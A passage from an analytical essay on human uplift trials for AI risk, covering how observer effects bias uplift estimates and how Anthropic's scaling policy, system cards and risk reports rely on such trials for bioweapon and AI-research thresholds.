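Hong and colleagues report a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical task. In their results, they write that this likely rules out effects greater than 2.62-fold, but in their discussion they describe the upper bound as excluding effects over 2.6-fold. The first wording is better, because even if the model is correct, there is a 2.5% chance that the effect is larger than 2.62-fold.

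The model allows for differences between people and between tasks, but not for people performing differently because they were in a trial. Any such reaction becomes part of the estimated effect of AI. If rivalry multiplied success in the no-AI arm by 1.12, as in the cell-growing example, the whole interval should move up by that factor, to between 0.83 and 2.94. If the pooled odds ratio of 1.21 applied only to the no-AI arm, in a task with a 12% success rate, the upper bound would be about 3.1.

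Confidence intervals do not account for this bias. They describe how much an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the trial with different people drawn from the same population. If each repetition used the same recordings, pay and instructions, and people reacted in the same way, each would have the same bias. Recruiting more people would narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

Researchers can widen an interval to allow for bias if they are willing to guess how large it might be. Suppose they are 95% sure that observer effects multiplied the ratio in the biology trial by something between 0.8 and 1.25, with no idea of the direction. If this uncertainty is independent of the statistical uncertainty, the two combine as follows on the logarithmic scale:

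Total variance = statistical variance + variance of the bias

The interval for the typical task grows only from 0.74–2.62 to about 0.71–2.72, because the trial was already so imprecise that a moderate bias hardly matters. METR's first trial was more precise, so bias matters more to its result. If observer effects could have changed its ratio by up to about 10% in either direction, its interval, a slowdown of 2% to 39%, would widen to include anything from a 1% speed-up to a 43% slowdown.

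Bias will matter more if trials become more precise. If the statistical uncertainty in the biology estimate shrank tenfold, the interval would be roughly 1.3 to 1.5. The same allowance for bias would then widen it to between 1.1 and 1.8, and most of the remaining uncertainty would come from bias, which adding participants could not reduce.

### How safety frameworks use uplift figures

Uplift trials have already influenced decisions about AI models, mostly through companies' own safety policies. The best-documented example is the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which the company has revised several times. It requires stronger safeguards for models that cross capability thresholds, which it describes in words. One threshold, added in March 2025, covers models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Another, quoted in *Do the biorisk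 evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use such weapons. Neither phrase specifies a risk ratio.

In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the protections for the second of these thresholds, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. One piece of evidence was an uplift trial in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of an index comparing AI companies' safety practices, each group had only 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors. The index listed no such trial for the other six companies it covered, although OpenAI had published one in 2024.

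Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than people with only the internet. It calls the trial, which left out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence, an imperfect proxy for a real attack. It doesn't mention that participants might have reacted to being studied or to working without AI.

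Anthropic did leave a more general margin for error. It applied the protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Under a rule like this, a company must show that a model is safe, which gives some protection against any source of uncertainty, including observer effects. But the rule works only if people doubt the evidence, and a trial in which rivalry hid the uplift could make a company wrongly confident that it had ruled out the danger.

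Anthropic also describes a 2024 laboratory trial with eight participants. There was no sign of uplift, and everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many experts believe, though it noted that the tasks were fairly basic. Participants may also have tried harder because they knew they were being studied. When a company uses the no-AI arm's results as evidence of what beginners can do unaided, as Anthropic did here, an observer effect matters even if it is equal in both arms.

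Human trials still matter in more recent decisions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes two uplift trials, one on creative biology and one on virology protocols. The higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons now concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team needs to make a novel weapon, and Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that this decision depended on evaluations that require a lot of human work. The more a decision relies on people's performance, the more their effort and expectations can influence it.

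The final judgements are again in words. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* rates the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones as low but with substantial uncertainty. It doesn't give an uplift figure or say how much bias such a figure might contain. Because these judgements combine many kinds of evidence, a modest bias in one trial is unlikely to reverse them. But without a numerical threshold, outsiders can't work out how large a bias would be needed to do so.

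Even an unbiased productivity trial wouldn't be enough to assess the risk that AI accelerates AI research. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its threshold refers to doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power or for experiments to finish. Anthropic has also said that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold requires more subjective assessments than the company would like.

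Laws are even less specific. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. As they describe them, these requirements concern evaluations in general and include no rule for correcting an uplift estimate. Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs and, where the question is changing quickly, combining uplift estimates with forecasts and scenarios. Different designs help with observer effects only if they don't all provoke the same reaction; for example, ten trials that all denied AI to people who wanted it could share the same bias.

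One of the experts they interviewed said that, from companies' reports, it is often "very difficult to know what was actually done" in an uplift study. Readers need at least the success rates in both arms to make the adjustments in this section. A company could also do the calculation itself and publish the result. For example, it could state how much better than usual the no-AI arm would have had to perform to hide that the model had crossed a threshold. If the measured ratio were 1.4 and the threshold were 2, that figure would be about 43%, far more than most observer effects researchers have measured. At a measured ratio of 1.8 it would be only 11%, and the company would have good reason to be cautious.

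Another approach is to study real misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) examines cases of people abusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and defines uplift as how much more harm they caused with AI than they would have without it. Anthropic judges this by the speed, scale and depth of their activities. These people had not volunteered for a study, had no researcher to please, and had not been randomly assigned to work without AI. But with no comparison group, Anthropic has to estimate what they would have achieved without AI. It can also study only the people it caught.
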